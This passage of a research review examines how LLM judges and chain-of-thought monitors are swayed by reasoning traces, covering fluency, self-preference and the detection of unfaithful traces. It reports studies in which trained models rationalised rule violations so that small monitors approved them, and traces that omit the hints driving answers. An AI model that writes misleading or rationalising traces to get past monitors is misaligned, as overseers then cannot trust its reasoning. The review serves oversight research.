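In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) followed a single model, Llama 3 8B, as its traces became more misleading. They trained it in five settings using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred outputs. In one setting, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, they rewarded it for preferring a risky option, a safe one, an immediate payoff or a delayed one.

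During testing, the model's prompt included a "constitution", a list of principles that called for the opposite of what it had learned in training. As training went on, the model followed these principles less and increasingly reinterpreted them to fit what it had learned to do. In one case, its instructions called for the greatest long-term benefit, but it chose an immediate payoff, partly because it might not need the later one in a year.

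Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning towards a conclusion chosen in advance. They distinguish it from unfaithfulness, because a model could report such reasoning accurately and still mislead a monitor. Their monitor judged whether the answer complied with the principles, so the experiment measures acceptance of an answer, not judgments of faithfulness.

The monitor was an untrained copy of the same small model. It judged each answer with and without the trace. Howe and Carroll counted the violations it flagged when it saw only the answer but approved when it also saw the trace. This number rose during training in all five settings.

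Some of the rise may have come from the model breaking its instructions more often, which gave the monitor more chances to be misled. The count also leaves out cases where the trace helped the monitor find a violation, and Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once. The count shows that reading a trace can make a small monitor change a correct verdict to a wrong one, but not how much this lowers the monitor's overall accuracy.

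A stronger monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was misled on only 0 to 2 of about 60 items, however long the training had lasted. It also rated motivated reasoning much as a researcher did, with scores within one point on a five-point scale for 46 of 50 sampled traces. The small model's ratings were so poor that Howe and Carroll stopped using them. But Gemini could reason before answering, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that and how much from using a stronger model.

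They point out that developers often use small monitors because large ones are slow and expensive. A common compromise is to have a small monitor refer doubtful cases to a larger one. This would fail for the traces in their experiment, because a small monitor persuaded by a trace would not flag the case as doubtful.

### Fluency or relevance?

In the experiments so far, a trace could have persuaded a judge through its writing, its claims or its support for an answer. Tu and colleagues tried to isolate fluency by inserting four true but irrelevant statements at either the start or the end of traces by Qwen3-8B. The statements included the facts that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days and that adults typically have 206 bones. The table shows the share of all answers that each judge accepted on a set of Natural Questions in which 44.8% of the answers were right.

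| Judge | Answer only | Unaltered trace | True facts at the start | True facts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.8% | 87.4% | 58.0% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 85.0% | 74.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

Every judge accepted fewer answers when the facts came at the start. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, this cancelled the entire effect of adding the trace. Facts at the end had a smaller effect, and Qwen3-32B accepted slightly more answers with them. Tu and colleagues compare this to a person who loses confidence in an argument that starts badly but forgives a stray remark at the end.

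They conclude that the natural fluency of traces is a key factor in misleading judges. But each inserted sentence is easy to read. The insertion makes the trace less relevant, since a trace about a music video now opens with the Earth's orbit. A judge might take this as a sign that the model malfunctioned or that somebody tampered with the text, and either would be a sensible reason to doubt the answer.

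Their reading has some merit, since coherence is one source of fluency, though on this broad definition almost any irrelevant remark reduces fluency. The experiment would still not show that smoother prose makes judges more lenient, because the researchers never changed the prose while keeping the content fixed. The equivalent change to the train trace would be to insert the boiling point of water before the false division, rather than to replace the plain version with the polished one.

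The judges also rejected many correct answers. Pass rates combine correct and incorrect answers, but some are low enough to set a minimum on how many correct answers the judge rejected. With facts at the start, DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 1.0% of all answers. Since 44.8% were correct, it must have rejected at least 97% of those. GPT-4o must have rejected at least 59% of the correct answers.

Tu and colleagues also replaced the true facts with false ones, for example that the Earth orbits the Sun in 100 days. One false fact at the start lowered GPT-4o's pass rate further, from 18.4% to 13.4%. Adding more false facts had no consistent effect. The pass rate rose to 23.4% in the version labelled "all wrong", but that version, as printed in the appendix, contains one fewer false claim than the version before it.

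Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, separated relevance from fluent writing more directly. They gave 14 judges an image, a question about it and an answer, and varied only the accompanying text. Some texts were traces or short justifications that supported the answer. Others were "vacuous", mentioning salient features and careful analysis but nothing about the particular image. The rest were traces for a different question, so a judge looking at one chart might read a competent analysis of another.

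| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Change in criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 23% | |
| Trace for this answer | 71% | 12% | −0.45 |
| Plain justification | 70% | 13% | −0.39 |
| Vacuous text | 54% | 25% | +0.08 |
| Trace for another question | 26% | 54% | +0.95 |

Judges became more lenient only when the text supported the answer they were judging. Vacuous text made them very slightly stricter. The comparison is imperfect because the paper's vacuous example ends by claiming only "moderate confidence", which might have made some judges stricter. Still, if fluent prose alone made judges more lenient, the vacuous text should have raised acceptance at least a little. Unrelated traces made judges much stricter, as irrelevant facts did in the experiment by Tu and colleagues.

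Persuasive writing also added nothing on average, and giving the judges a reason for the answer was apparently enough. Cai and colleagues had a model rewrite the support for each answer using 41 techniques, including threats and appeals to authority. With these versions, judges rejected wrong answers 12.5 percentage points less often, about the same drop as with a plain justification (12.7). Three models, including the one that had written the versions, rated how much rhetoric each technique had added, and these ratings did not correlate with the technique's effect on the judges.

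*Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that changes in wording alone increased false passes by judges of AI agents less than false claims about progress did.

Text that contains no reasoning can still lead some judges to accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of models that check answers during training, cites a study in which single symbols or generic opening phrases of a trace raised the average false acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama 3 70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5 72B. The rate for GPT-4o was 14.6%. The effect may therefore depend heavily on the judge, and the two judges with the higher rates are now old.

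### Judges released in 2026

GPT-4o counted as a strong judge in the experiment by Tu and colleagues but would not count as one today. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on 350 pairs of answers labelled for correctness. GPT-4o agreed with the labels on 67% of the pairs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both released in February 2026, agreed on 96%. A judge that can work out the right answer has less need to rely on a trace, so the newer models might be harder to mislead.

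The experiment by Cai and colleagues is the closest test of this question, as it included several models from 2026. Reading the traces lowered the 14 judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by an average of 13.8 percentage points. The rate fell by about 20 points for the eight open-weight judges, which were mostly small. It fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary judges and did not fall for the other two.

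| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with trace | Right answers rejected, without → with trace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65% → 73% | 10% → 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59% → 70% | 6% → 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% → 37% | 10% → 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72% → 66% | 23% → 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (open-weight) | 59% → 88% | 21% → 2% |

There were only 96 wrong answers, so small changes for a single judge may be due to chance. The two exceptions seem to have different causes. Supporting text changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgments about as little as vacuous text did. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at separating right answers from wrong ones when given any text in the form of an explanation, unless the explanation belonged to another question. But on a separate set of questions about objects in images, Luna too accepted more wrong answers when given supporting explanations.

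On average, the judges' criterion for accepting an answer changed, while their sensitivity (d′) rose by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.31). Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so accuracy alone would not have revealed most of the rise in false acceptances. Tu and colleagues, by contrast, saw a large loss of sensitivity with DeepSeek's traces, although their tasks and models were also different.

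When Cai and colleagues repeated the experiment with judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, and with several numerical scales, explanations still raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.08 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the main experiment. So the ban on reasoning in the earlier study by Tu and colleagues probably isn't the only reason its judges were misled.

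How well a judge can check the answer seems to matter more. The main set of questions was hard for these models, and the judges answered only 52% correctly themselves. On an easier set, they answered 93% correctly and rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers when they saw no explanation. Persuasive explanations lowered the rejection rate to about 77%. The effect was smaller than on the main set but did not disappear, even though the judges could usually have found the right answer by looking at the image.

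In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, judges could see the evidence against every bad recommendation, and detailed traces increased false alarms but did not hide errors. Judges named the unmet requirement in 98% of their rejections of bad recommendations. The extra false alarms came mainly from the three open-weight judges. When reviews were not labelled by restaurant, the most elaborate trace increased one open-weight model's false alarm rate from 58% to 96%. The rate rose only from 22% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Claude Opus 4.7, and these increases could easily be due to chance.

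These results and those of Cai and colleagues point in opposite directions but are compatible. A judge that can read the evidence can check each claim in the trace against it, and the more claims the trace makes, the more a suspicious judge can find unproven. A judge that can't work out what an image shows may have little to rely on except the trace. Most monitoring of difficult work probably falls between these two cases, with some claims easy to check and others nearly impossible.

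Tests of other biases suggest that judges have improved in some respects. For all 21 judges they tested, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.011) between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's preference. One of those judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, strongly preferred padded answers in Soumik's experiment, so the result may depend on whether the extra length comes from padding or from ordinary differences between answers.

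Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran the same bias tests on LLM judges from 2024 and 2026. The newer judges, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts when two answers swapped places.

The same study found much larger biases in typed decision models, a recent kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Rewriting the better of two answers in an emotional tone lowered the accuracy of a typical model of this kind from 99% to 42%. A monitor's release date therefore doesn't reliably indicate how easily wording will sway it. Typed decision models cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the LLM judges from 2026, so a developer with millions of outputs to check has a strong reason to use them. However, Lukassen and colleagues tested the judges on pairs of answers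 without traces, so their results don't show how either kind would respond to a persuasive trace from a model of its own generation.

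## Why would a language model be swayed by style?

People seem to trust smooth text partly because it feels easy to read. A language model has no known feeling of ease, so we can't simply apply that explanation to LLM judges. A judge might favour text that it finds predictable, or it might have learned from human ratings to prefer polished text. It might also accept the claims in a trace because it can't check them. The evidence on these three explanations mostly concerns which answers judges prefer or accept, not whether they rate a trace as faithful.

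### Predictable text

A language model gives every token a probability based on the text before it. Perplexity measures how surprising a whole passage is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log p(token | earlier text))

Here N is the number of tokens. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A clumsier wording of the same claim might get 1/2, 1/16, 1/4 and 1/8, for a perplexity of about 5.7. Low perplexity is perhaps the closest thing a model has to easy reading, although it is something we calculate rather than an experience.

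Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B rate short texts that people had also rated. They subtracted the human rating from the model's and correlated the difference with the likelihood of the text. A correlation of zero would mean no bias. For sentences written from structured data, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2. It was higher for ratings of relevance (0.43 and 0.28) than for ratings of fluency (0.26 and 0.20), so the bias was stronger for a quality that has little to do with smooth prose.

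But Ohi and colleagues define likelihood as the probability of the whole text, without dividing by its length, so a sentence that omits some of the data tends to be more likely because it is shorter. A judge that overlooked omissions could therefore show this bias without preferring predictable wording. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) found in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* that judges of summaries preferred text with lower perplexity.

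In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) used perplexity to explain self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own output. They tested judges on pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on. GPT-4 agreed with the human vote 94.5% of the time when people preferred its answer to a rival's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's.

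Wataoka and colleagues then measured perplexity for six open models. Four of them favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and treated their own answers much as they treated other answers of similar perplexity. The researchers concluded that self-preference is essentially a preference for familiar text. However, they could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference.

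Newer studies suggest that predictability is only part of the explanation. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open-weight families compared answers but never saw their own. An answer got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from the others. Judges also found answers from their own family more predictable, with a typical perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for other answers. The odds that a judge would favour an answer were about 35% higher if it came from the judge's family, and about 12% higher after the researchers accounted for predictability. Awuni and colleagues call this a description and not proof of a cause, since predictability could stand in for something else that related models share.

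*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared how often judges wrongly passed their own failures with how often they wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 between the two rates means no self-preference. Among the quarter of outputs most predictable to the judges, the ratio was 0.94 for following instructions and 1.03 for medical advice, but 1.48 for code (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61). If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio should have been close to 1 in all three.

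The link also looks modest in *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of judges that compare answers in different languages. One judge's preferences correlated only weakly with the difference in perplexity (−0.3 to −0.4), so that difference accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of their variation. At equal perplexity, the judge still tended to prefer answers in English.

Perplexity also depends on a text's claims as well as its style. A model that can divide gives "2.5" a high probability after "150/60 =", so the false "2.25" in the train trace would raise perplexity, however neat the surrounding prose. A preference for predictable text is therefore partly a preference for text that agrees with what the model has learned. To isolate the effect of style, an experimenter would have to reword a text so that its perplexity changed but its claims did not. Wataoka, Awuni and their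 colleagues compared answers that differed in both perplexity and claims.

In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, fluent but vacuous texts made judges no more lenient, which is also hard to explain if judges simply favor predictable prose.

### A taste learned from human ratings

Developers train many models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Often they first train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, so that the scores reproduce the choices:

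P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

As in the correction for length, σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. Suppose raters choose the better formatted of two equally good answers 60% of the time. To match them, the reward model has to score the formatted answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A judge trained on these scores would learn to favor formatting without any instruction to do so. A chatbot trained to get high scores might format nearly everything, even though the raters had only a mild preference.

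People do have some of the preferences that judges would need to have learned from them. The voters in Wataoka and colleagues' data also favoured low-perplexity answers, and readers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues trusted longer explanations more. But judges often have stronger preferences than people. Most judges in the study by Mikhailov and colleagues favoured long answers more than people did. Judges may also have preferences that people lack. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) cites an experiment in which LLM judges penalised expressions of uncertainty and people did not.

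A judge that only copied its raters would have the same biases they do. A mismatch between judges and people doesn't rule out inheritance, though, because training can exaggerate a slight preference, and the people in these studies are probably not the ones whose ratings shaped the judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of four judge models and suggests that the fourth, Skywork, may lack it because it was trained differently. The paper also warns that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such biases.

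None of these comparisons traces a judge's preference for polished answers back to particular ratings. A direct test would train two copies of the same reward model, one on ordinary ratings and one on ratings in which polished and plain answers of equal quality win equally often. If only the first copy gave polished answers higher scores than equally good plain ones, the preference would come from the ratings.

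### Claims the judge cannot check

Some of what looks like a weakness for style may arise because the judge can't solve the problem itself. A judge that can't work out how long the train takes can't reject "150/60 = 2.25 hours", and may treat it as information. This fits Cai and colleagues' findings that plain reasons misled judges about as much as persuasive ones, and that reasons had less effect on easier questions.

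The gap between weak and strong judges in the experiment by Tu and colleagues also fits this explanation, but the two groups differ in training and preferences as well as ability. General ability also gave the strong judges only limited protection against DeepSeek's traces. A better test would sort the questions by whether the judge can answer them alone, then check whether traces mislead it only on the ones it can't.

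A judge may also miss a mistake because it made the same one. When GPT-5 judged code in the study by Pombal and colleagues, it wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed, but only about 2% of those that unrelated models' programs had failed. This might be because stronger models make subtler mistakes, so the researchers looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and a similarly capable model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own failures as the other model's.

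This controls for the difficulty of the test but not for a shared misunderstanding. A model that misread the task when writing the program may misread it the same way when judging, so the program looks right to it. Recognising its own work could also affect a model's judgment. Among open-weight judges, the ratio for code was 1.88 when the judge identified the program as its own and 0.72 when it did not. But a judge might recognise its work because the program takes the approach it would have taken.

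### Reasoning before the verdict

If judges go wrong because they don't check, letting them reason first should help. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* by having small Qwen3 models judge pairs of answers, one of them known to be better. They introduced a cue that should not matter and measured how often the judge's verdict stayed the same. For the padding test, another model made the worse answer wordier. The table shows the results for the 4B model. The last column, calculated from the published figures, covers only difficult chat questions and reasoning problems.

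| Cue | Consistent verdicts, reported average, without → with reasoning | Difficult chat and reasoning only |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the two answers | 83.4% → 91.3% | 74.6% → 88.2% |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% → 91.8% | 81.8% → 90.0% |
| Name of a supposed author, such as ChatGPT | 91.2% → 93.2% | 86.1% → 90.2% |
| Supposed author's social group | 87.8% → 93.2% | 81.7% → 91.7% |
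| Irrelevant story about the author | 89.2% → 93.8% | 84.3% → 92.8% |
| Padding in the worse answer | 73.9% → 83.5% | 73.9% → 83.5% |

Every cue influenced the judge less when the judge reasoned first. Padding had the largest reported gain in consistency, 9.6 points, but also the lowest consistency before and after, so Jayarao and colleagues treat it as an exception.

Padding is less of an exception than the averages suggest. The researchers tested it only on difficult chat questions and reasoning problems, where the judge without reasoning was least accurate, while the averages for the other cues include easier material. On these two kinds of question, the judge without reasoning was about as consistent for padding as for answer order. With reasoning, the judge was still least consistent for padding, but nearly all of the difference was in difficult chat, where consistency reached only 71.9%.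 On reasoning problems it reached 95.1%, about the same as for the other cues.

Jayarao and colleagues do not establish why padding remained harder to resist. A plausible reason is that padding changes the answer itself, so the judge has to read the extra text to find that it adds nothing, while it can ignore the other cues because they leave the answers unchanged. On a reasoning problem, the judge can work out the solution and disregard the rest, but difficult chat questions often have no solution to work out.

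The gains in consistency may also reflect greater ability rather than a separate resistance to style. Reasoning raised the 4B model's accuracy from 60% to 79% on difficult chat and from 77% to 96% on reasoning problems, and a judge that can identify the better answer is less likely to change its verdict. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got only 46.6% of difficult chat pairs right even with reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues describe such scores as worse than chance, but that model failed to give a usable verdict 7% of the time. If those cases count as errors, guessing on the rest would give 46.5%, so the model may have just been guessing.

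Reasoning doesn't seem to reduce every bias. When Pombal and colleagues turned up the reasoning effort of two proprietary judges, self-preference did not fall. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. The intervals are wide, and the ratio can rise even when a judge passes fewer of its own failures, if it improves more at catching other models' failures. Cai and colleagues also found that explanations misled judges even when the judges reasoned first.

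### Do a judge's reasons explain its verdict?

A judge's stated reasons are also a kind of trace, and they can leave out what caused its verdict.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached made-up labels to pairs of answers and asked six judges for a choice and a short reason. On factual questions, swapping the labels "new (2025)" and "old (1950)" shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points. Some of that shift may be sensible, since the age of an answer can matter for a factual question. But none of GPT-4o's reasons mentioned the date, so anyone who read them would have concluded that it played no role. Two open-weight judges mentioned the date in about half of their reasons on factual questions, but almost never when they judged creative writing.

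Tapwal and colleagues tested the effect of style directly, using five small open-weight models as judges, mostly to compare two paraphrases of the same summary. When the researchers padded one summary or made its tone more confident, the judges' choices moved towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points. The judges' explanations echoed the change in 30% to 55% of cases for padding and 48% to 67% for confidence. For example, a judge might describe extra length as useful detail.

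Tapwal and colleagues also report that changing only the labels greatly changed the explanations, even when the verdict stayed the same. The average distance was 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale where identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones would score about 0.5. Two explanations of the same verdict are unlikely to be further apart than unrelated texts, so this figure is best set aside. In any case, the researchers treat stable explanations as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A judge could give the same reasons every time and still have decided on other grounds.

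Judges were swayed more, by 8 to 14 points, when the instructions told them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the printed prompt, the verdict comes before the explanation, so this result doesn't show that reasoning first is harmful. Judges were swayed less, moving by at most 2 points, when they had to quote evidence, then score it and only then decide. However, without any cue they called 82% to 94% of the pairs a tie. That was correct for paraphrases, but it doesn't show whether these judges would notice a real difference.

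### Similar behaviour, unknown cause

Polish often makes both people and LLM judges more lenient without making them much worse at telling right from wrong, and both seem harder to mislead when they know enough to check a claim. Both can also learn to use the cue differently. Unkelbach trained people to treat easy reading as a sign of falsehood. Ohi and colleagues showed LLM judges eight examples that a model had badly misrated because of the text's likelihood, along with the human ratings. The correlation that measures the bias fell from 0.17 to 0.02 in Llama 2, but only from 0.38 to 0.32 in GPT-3.5.

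The causes may still be quite different in people and models. Psychologists can ask people how easy a text felt to read, but they disagree about how much that feeling explains. Researchers can calculate a judge model's perplexity exactly, but a correlation between perplexity and the judge's verdicts doesn't show that it relies on predictability to reach them. The cause matters for monitor design because rewording the trace should help if predictable wording sways the judge, but if the judge can't check the claims, false ones will mislead it however they are worded.

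## Can a monitor tell a faithful trace from one that only reads well?

Suppose two models answer the train question with 16:55, and both write "150/60 = 2.25 hours. 14:40 + 2.25 h = 16:55." The first model did the division, got it wrong and used the result, while the second copied the time from the colleague's note. Only the first model's trace is faithful, but the two traces are identical. A monitor that sees only the trace must give both the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them however carefully it reads.

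Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, describe faithfulness as a relation between a trace and the model's computation, not a property of the trace alone. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes by which a prompt can affect an answer, one through the trace and one that bypasses it. A transcript doesn't show whether the answer depended on the trace, so a researcher has to change the trace and see whether the answer changes.

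A monitor can still beat chance if faithful and unfaithful traces tend to be worded differently. The highest accuracy that any reader of the text alone can reach is:

best accuracy = sum over texts of P(text) × max[P(faithful | text), P(unfaithful | text)]

If 80 of every 100 traces with the wording above come from models that did the division, the best policy is to accept them all, which is right 80% of the time, and rereading them can't improve on that. If training leads models to write the same neat derivation however they reached the answer, the wording will carry less information about how they reached it. Even the best possible reader will then do little better than someone who gives every trace the same verdict, whichever is correct more often.

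The wording of a trace seems to carry some information about which steps affect the answer. Du and colleagues found that capable LLM judges picked out the steps that changed a model's answer better than a simple baseline did, though they fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. But Scalena and colleagues found that a trace can also continue after the answer is settled, and *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that this was the most common mismatch between traces and the timing of answers in nine open-weight models.

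A monitor that also has the prompt could notice that the false division gives exactly the time in the colleague's note, which would be an odd coincidence if the model had ignored the note. But when the note gives the right time, a correct calculation would match it anyway, so the match wouldn't be suspicious.

### Errors that a reader can find

A monitor can tell from a trace's text whether steps contradict one another and, to some extent, whether any are missing. A monitor with the sources can also check whether they support the trace's claims. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested how well LLM judges detect illogical and missing steps. They call both problems failures of faithfulness, but by the definitions used here, illogical steps are failures of validity and missing steps are failures of completeness.

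They took 450 solutions to competition mathematics problems, typically 13 steps long, in which human annotators had approved every step. They had a model replace one step from the middle of each solution with a version that read plausibly but did not follow, for example by changing "5! = 120" to "4! = 24". The judges were three models from 2025. In the single-step test, a judge saw the solution up to the replaced step and said whether that step followed. In the whole-solution test, it had to name the faulty step or report that there was none. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates.

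| Judge | Single step: errors caught | Single step: correct steps flagged | Single step: d′ | Whole solution: errors reported | Whole solution: right step named | Whole solution: correct solutions flagged | Whole solution: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 2.15 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 2.15 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% | 1.21 |
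| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 2.66 | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% | 1.81 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most errors in single steps, but it was no better than GPT-4.1 at telling flawed steps from sound ones. It only flagged steps more readily. All three judges did worse with whole solutions. If half of the solutions were flawed, 38% of GPT-4.1's alarms would be false.

Some of this is expected, because every extra step is another chance for a false alarm. If o4-mini had an independent 10.4% chance of wrongly flagging each step, it would flag 76% of correct 13-step solutions. It actually flagged 40%. When the judges misidentified the faulty step, they tended to pick an earlier one, perhaps because they stopped at the first step that looked suspicious.

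Errors in prose seem to have been harder to catch than errors in symbols. o4-mini caught 93% of swapped numbers and 95% of swapped operators, but only 81% of the 37 more heavily reworded steps. The faulty steps it accepted contained fewer mathematical symbols and more procedural words such as "let" and "substitute". This could matter for polished traces, which often use sentences where a plain trace uses symbols. However, Mittal and Arike did not present the same error in both forms.

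They also deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps from correct solutions and asked the judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% of these steps gone, GPT-4.1 still gave an average rating of 2.95, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 3.29 and o4-mini gave 2.91, against a reference score of 2.17. Human readers also had the most trouble with omissions in the experiment by Park and colleagues.

The reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which was also one of the judges, rather than from human raters. GPT-4.1 produced them with access to the original solution and the removed steps. It gave 2.17 with this access and 2.95 without it. Being shown the deletions may have made its scoring harsher, but the gap also suggests that an incomplete trace contains few signs of what was left out.

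Mittal and Arike infer that judges take surface coherence as evidence of completeness. They did not test this by varying coherence while keeping the omitted steps the same. The judges may instead have supplied the missing steps themselves, since a reader who can solve the problem may not notice that an intermediate line is absent.

A judge with a perfect score on these tests could still be unable to tell an auditor whether a trace is faithful. The benchmark treats the unaltered solutions as faithful because every step is correct, but nobody checked whether the models that wrote them used those steps to reach their answers.

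### What expert labels record

*SIFT* (2026) points out that nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers who test monitors on it either plant a decisive cue that the trace omits or ask experts to judge whether the trace is faithful.

For FaithCoT-Bench, Shen and colleagues had their two experts label every trace separately and record how confident they were. The experts then discussed every case of disagreement or low confidence, checked each other's labels, and discarded the cases they could not resolve. Agreement on the final labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

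κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. These figures describe the labels after discussion, so they show that the experts reached a consensus but not how often two experts would agree independently.

The experts checked the text for eight signs of unfaithfulness. The most common were skipping a necessary step (24%) and dwelling on the reasons for the chosen answer while neglecting the alternatives (20%). Neither sign shows what the model did. A trace that discusses only one option is faithful if the model considered only that option. When a trace omits a step, the model may or may not have computed it.

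Some of the published examples show how uncertain these judgments are. In one, the stated reason for the label is "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning". In another, the model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It derived the word from the Greek for deep sleep and correctly concluded that it had not stood for anything. The experts marked this trace as unfaithful because it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation, but a reversal is hard to find in it. Many of the labels may be right, but they record how a trace looks to an informed reader.

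Shen and colleagues then tested 11 methods of detecting unfaithful traces against these labels. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of unfaithful traces it caught with the share of its flags that were right. An LLM judge that assessed the whole trace did best overall, with scores between 42 and 79 out of 100. A judge that checked each step for errors did worse in 14 of 16 comparisons, as we would expect if wrong reasoning and unfaithful reasoning are different. The prompt for judging faithfulness describes the same two causes of unfaithfulness that the experts used, so a high score shows that the judge applied their criteria well, but not that the criteria track the model's computation.

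The whole-trace judge's F1 was 65 to 79 on traces from two small open-weight models, but 42 to 71 on traces from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shen and colleagues conclude that stronger models write more deceptively plausible traces. But F1 also falls when unfaithful traces are rarer, as they were for the stronger models. A detector that catches 80% of unfaithful traces and wrongly flags 20% of faithful ones has an F1 of 80 if half of all traces are unfaithful, but 55 if 15% are. Kappa is less distorted by this, and the kappa results are mixed. On logic questions, the judge agreed with the experts better on GPT-4o-mini's traces (0.59) than on either small model's (0.46 and 0.47).

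The method most relevant to fluency was one of the weakest. It scored the traces of the two open-weight models by perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is. Its agreement with the experts' labels was about chance, with kappa ranging from −0.11 to 0.06. The experts did not judge fluent traces to be clearly more or less faithful, so a monitor that trusted them more would have been relying on a cue with almost no information about faithfulness.

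### Mentioning a hint or relying on it

An experimenter who plants a hint has good evidence of what changed the answer and doesn't have to infer it from the trace. But somebody still has to decide whether the trace acknowledges the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) uses the same 10,276 cases as *Lie to Me* to show how much measured faithfulness depends on that decision.

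Young scored every trace in three ways. A search for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested", found acknowledgements in 74.4% of traces. When a panel of three LLMs also checked the traces without a match, the rate rose to 82.6%, the higher of the two overall rates given earlier. The lower rate, 69.7%, came from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

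The gap was widest for the hint about a professor's opinion, where the search with the panel counted 97.3% of traces as faithful and Claude counted 53.9%. The search with the panel counted 883 traces as faithful that Claude did not, while the reverse happened for just 2. A typical disputed trace mentions the professor's suggestion and then presents a careful analysis that reaches the same answer. The two methods agreed on 56.5% of all traces with this hint, but given their different rates, they would agree on 53.7% by chance, so kappa is only 0.06.

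Young considers both readings defensible, since one measures whether the trace mentions the hint and the other whether it presents the answer as depending on the hint. Dependence seems the better test for an auditor. All of these models had switched to the hinted answer, so a trace that presents the answer as independently derived is probably a rationalisation.

The choice of method also changes which models look faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the search with the panel (98.9%) and seventh by Claude's judgments (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% by one method and 74.8% by the other. Yanda Chen and colleagues reported 39% for it in 2025, though with a different prompt and model version. Readers can learn very little from one such figure if the developer doesn't say how it was obtained.

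Young had no human labels to compare with these scores. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, checked a smaller judge against human labels on 100 traces, and it matched them on 80. The labels recorded only whether the trace said that the hint had influenced the answer. They also argue that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. If so, even a perfect count of acknowledgements would not measure faithfulness.

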